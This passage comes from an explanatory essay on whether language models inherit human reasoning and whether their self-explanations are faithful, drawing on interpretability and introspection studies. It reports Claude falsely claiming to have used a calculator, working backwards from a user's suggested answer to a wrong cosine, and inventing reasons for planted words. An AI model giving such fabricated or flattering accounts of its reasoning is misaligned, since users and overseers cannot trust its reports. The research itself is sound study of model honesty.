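In another task, models saw what someone had chosen and had to infer what that person liked. For example, if someone passes over a bag with a toffee and three chocolates for a bag with only a toffee, we might conclude that they dislike chocolate. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's. Psychologists have found that people interpret each other's choices as if they were rational, even though their own often aren't. Models may therefore have learned how people think about other people better than how people choose. Convergence could explain this result too, because GPT-4o's inferences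 also correlated at up to 0.95 with those of a rational model.

Liu and colleagues suggest that edited text is part of the reason. Writers and editors correct mistakes in books, news articles and blog posts, so a model sees fewer mistakes than people make. In the coat example, suppose 30% of people let the two percentages cancel, and half of these mistakes are corrected before publication. A model that matched its training text perfectly would then make the mistake 15% of the time, so it would be more rational than people despite having inherited all the reasoning that the text expresses.

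Liu and colleagues don't test this idea, and their results only partly fit it. If editing were the main cause, quick predictions should also have been too rational, but they weren't. A simpler explanation for the step-by-step predictions is that text which works out two expected values usually goes on to recommend the higher one, edited or not. Text can also over-represent error, since psychologists publish people's mistakes about gambles and rarely write about the easy choices that everyone gets right.

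Researchers could test this directly because some websites keep every earlier version of a page. They could train one small model on the first drafts and another on the final versions, then have both solve the same problems and predict how people would solve them. The topics and most of the writers would be the same, so a difference in error rates would suggest that the editing caused it. Forum posts that their writers later corrected would work better than encyclopedia articles, which seldom contain anyone's reasoning about money.

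### How Claude adds and how it explains adding

When a model explains its own answer, the explanation can be wrong in a revealing way. The example of Claude adding 36 and 59, which appeared earlier, is worth following step by step. Anthropic's researchers traced the sum through features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable:

1. Some features respond to the approximate size of the two numbers, and others respond to their last digits.
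2. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
3. On a parallel path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. This works like an entry in a memorised addition table.
4. The two results together favour 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, but none of these steps involves carrying. They also analysed the answer 95 in that conversation and found the same features active.

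There is good evidence that the model uses the addition-table feature to add. The feature is also active in text where nobody would think to explain a sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960, where the model has to predict the publication year, 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

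A model's explanation of how it did a sum can differ from what it computed because the answer and the explanation are separate predictions. In the training text, "36 + 59 =" is followed by 95, and a question about how someone did the sum is followed by an account of carrying the 1. The training loss doesn't compare that account with what the network did. A researcher who relied on Claude's explanation would wrongly conclude that it adds by the method taught in school.

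Part of the process resembles human arithmetic, since people also memorise the sums of single digits. People may not explain their methods any better, either. An adult who adds 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1 might still describe carrying if a teacher asked. But the mismatch probably isn't peculiar to Claude's way of adding, because other models also use unusual methods. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Llama 3.1 8B uses circular representations of numbers to add, and even to work out which month comes six months after August, a method few people would give as their own.

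The same doubt applies to the reasons models gave for their verdicts on economic policy. The reasons and the verdicts could come from different parts of the training text. So could the models' disapproval of a judgement about surgeons and their own estimates, which supported that judgement.

Steps that a model writes before its answer differ somewhat from explanations it gives afterwards, because the model can use the steps in what follows. Anthropic's researchers found both real and fake steps. When Claude had to take the square root of 0.64, its internal activity showed it computing the root. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute internally, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one. In another version, the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude worked backwards from 4 and wrote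 that the cosine was 0.8, when it is about 0.76. A reasoning model's written steps are therefore better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, but any single step may have been written to reach a conclusion that the model already had.

### Whether a model can predict itself

If models take their explanations from human text, a self-report is interesting only when it contains something the text couldn't have supplied, such as how that particular model would answer a particular question. Binder and colleagues (2024) trained each model to answer questions about its own hypothetical output, such as what the second character would be, and trained other models on the same facts about that model's behaviour. Each model predicted itself better than the others could predict it. The researchers concluded that a model has privileged access to itself, meaning information that an outside observer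 lacks.

That conclusion has two problems. A model might work out its answer silently and then read off the second character, which would be a very limited kind of self-knowledge. Two models can also differ in many ways, so one may be bad at predicting the other for reasons unrelated to access.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, deal with the second problem by comparing a model with its near twins. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and measured a model's preference in two ways. One was the difference between the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

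log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to sentences with its answers when asked which sentence was better English. If the model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random start.

An experiment on grammar with 21 open-weight models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, showed no sign that models have privileged access to their own probabilities. A model's answers matched a near-identical model's probabilities about as well as its own, and the match worsened only as the models became less similar. Models did well at grammar whether measured by their answers or their probabilities, but the two measures agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).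 A second experiment, on predicting words, also showed no sign of privileged access.

This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because they trained their models for the task and Song and colleagues did not. Models may also have little to report about themselves on the subject of grammar, although the analysis used only sentence pairs on which the models disagreed. Still, the method would be useful for economic questions. If a model says it would refuse an offer of $2, and that statement fits a very similar model's behaviour equally well, the statement may be a general judgement about unfair offers rather than a fact about the model.

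### Describing preferences that came from training

Another approach is to train a tendency into a model using examples that don't describe it. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Other models, trained to write insecure code, could state that their code was insecure.

Human text might still explain this. People who take big gambles often call themselves risk-takers. If a model simulates whichever character the context or training suggests, training on risky choices could make it more likely to simulate a gambler, including how a gambler describes himself. The self-description would be correct, but the model wouldn't need to examine itself to produce it.

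Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used preferences that no familiar character has. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 imaginary buyers. Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. Each buyer gave random weights from −100 to 100 to five attributes, and picked the option with the higher weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

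Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, and the two condos differ only in these features. One condo scores 0.5 on height and 1 on area, for a total of 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 1 = 0. The other scores 0.25 on height and 0 on area, for a total of 20, so Macbeth picks it. The models received 50 choices by each buyer but never the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues estimated the trained models' weights from thousands of new choices, and separately asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Versions without the training gave reports that hardly correlated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about condos doesn't explain the accuracy. When the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the buyers, the correlations for the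 other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

This is the best evidence here that a self-report can go beyond the training text. Nobody has written that Macbeth dislikes large condos, and the models made their choices and reported their weights in separate conversations, so they couldn't infer the weights from their choices. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect, since a model might, for example, imagine a few choices and summarise them. Even a perfect report of the weights can't show whether the model adds up all five attributes, as in the formula, or compares the condos on one attribute at a time, as a person might.

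### Planted concepts

Researchers can check a model's report about its internal state most directly by creating that state themselves. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a Claude model's internal activity when the prompt was about a word such as "bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything.

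With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. It reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. The base models often claimed to detect injections that hadn't happened, and their rate of correct detection was no higher than this false-alarm rate. Pretraining on human text evidently wasn't enough for this ability to show.

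In another experiment, Claude gave a true report together with an invented explanation. Lindsey forced an unrelated word into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude normally said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had planted the word's concept in Claude's earlier activity, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own. It then made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

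Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. A report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, that dependence must be internal, and the model must have registered the state before putting it into words. The last condition is the hardest to show, because a model with "bread" added to its activity is more likely to write "bread" even if it hasn't registered the state first. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this condition.

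In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on a large Qwen model and a large Llama model, and also found no false alarms. Depending on the injection layer, Qwen detected up to 54% of injections but correctly named at most 14%, and Llama detected up to 32% and correctly named at most 13%, excluding incoherent answers. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time. If Qwen had any access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should at least have been related to it.

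Timing supports the same view. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it detected injections about as often as before, but at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses also came earlier in the answer than right ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something unusual has happened, and that the right word appears later because the injection keeps pushing them to write it. They compare this with an influential 1977 theory by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson that people often make up explanations for their behaviour after the fact.

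Lederman and Mahowald's controls are a reason for caution even about detection. At one of the settings where detection looked most genuine, 29% of trials with an injection also led Qwen to report feeling as though it had hands. In 16%, it confirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Real detection was more common than either, but at many other layers Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. They interpreted that last control differently in an earlier version of their paper. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, also in 2026, report evidence that models do have some access to the content of an injection. Lederman and Mahowald object that the method used in that study doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from merely being more likely to mention it.

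Mahowald also co-wrote the negative study on grammar. The two results are compatible because noticing a disturbance is a different ability from reading one's own word probabilities. All of these experiments used models that are now old, and Lindsey found that the most capable models performed best, so current models may do better.

### What a self-report can show about inheritance

The inheritance hypothesis is about where a model's reasoning came from, which even perfect introspection couldn't reveal. A model with full access to its current computation would still have no record of which documents shaped it. Similarly, someone who rounds prices up before adding them may not know whether they learned this from a parent or worked it out in a shop. So if a model writes that it learned fairness from human authors, or that it worked out its views independently, that isn't evidence for or against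 the hypothesis.

A false explanation can be better evidence of inheritance than a true one. If Claude had carried the 1 and said so, it might have been describing its own computation. But it said so without carrying the 1, so the description must have another source. The obvious source is text in which people explain sums (or text by models that had learned from such people). In that case Claude inherited the explanation, but we would need separate evidence to show that it also inherited its method of adding.

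Self-reports are most useful for suggesting what to test. Researchers can check a report about preferences against new choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did, and a report about steps by testing inside the model. For example, if a model's explanation of its answer to the jacket problem starts with working out the raised price, researchers can change that price inside the model, as in the test described earlier. The explanation was right about that step if the answer changes to match. If the answer stays the same, the model may have found it another way, or the researchers may have missed a second copy of the number.
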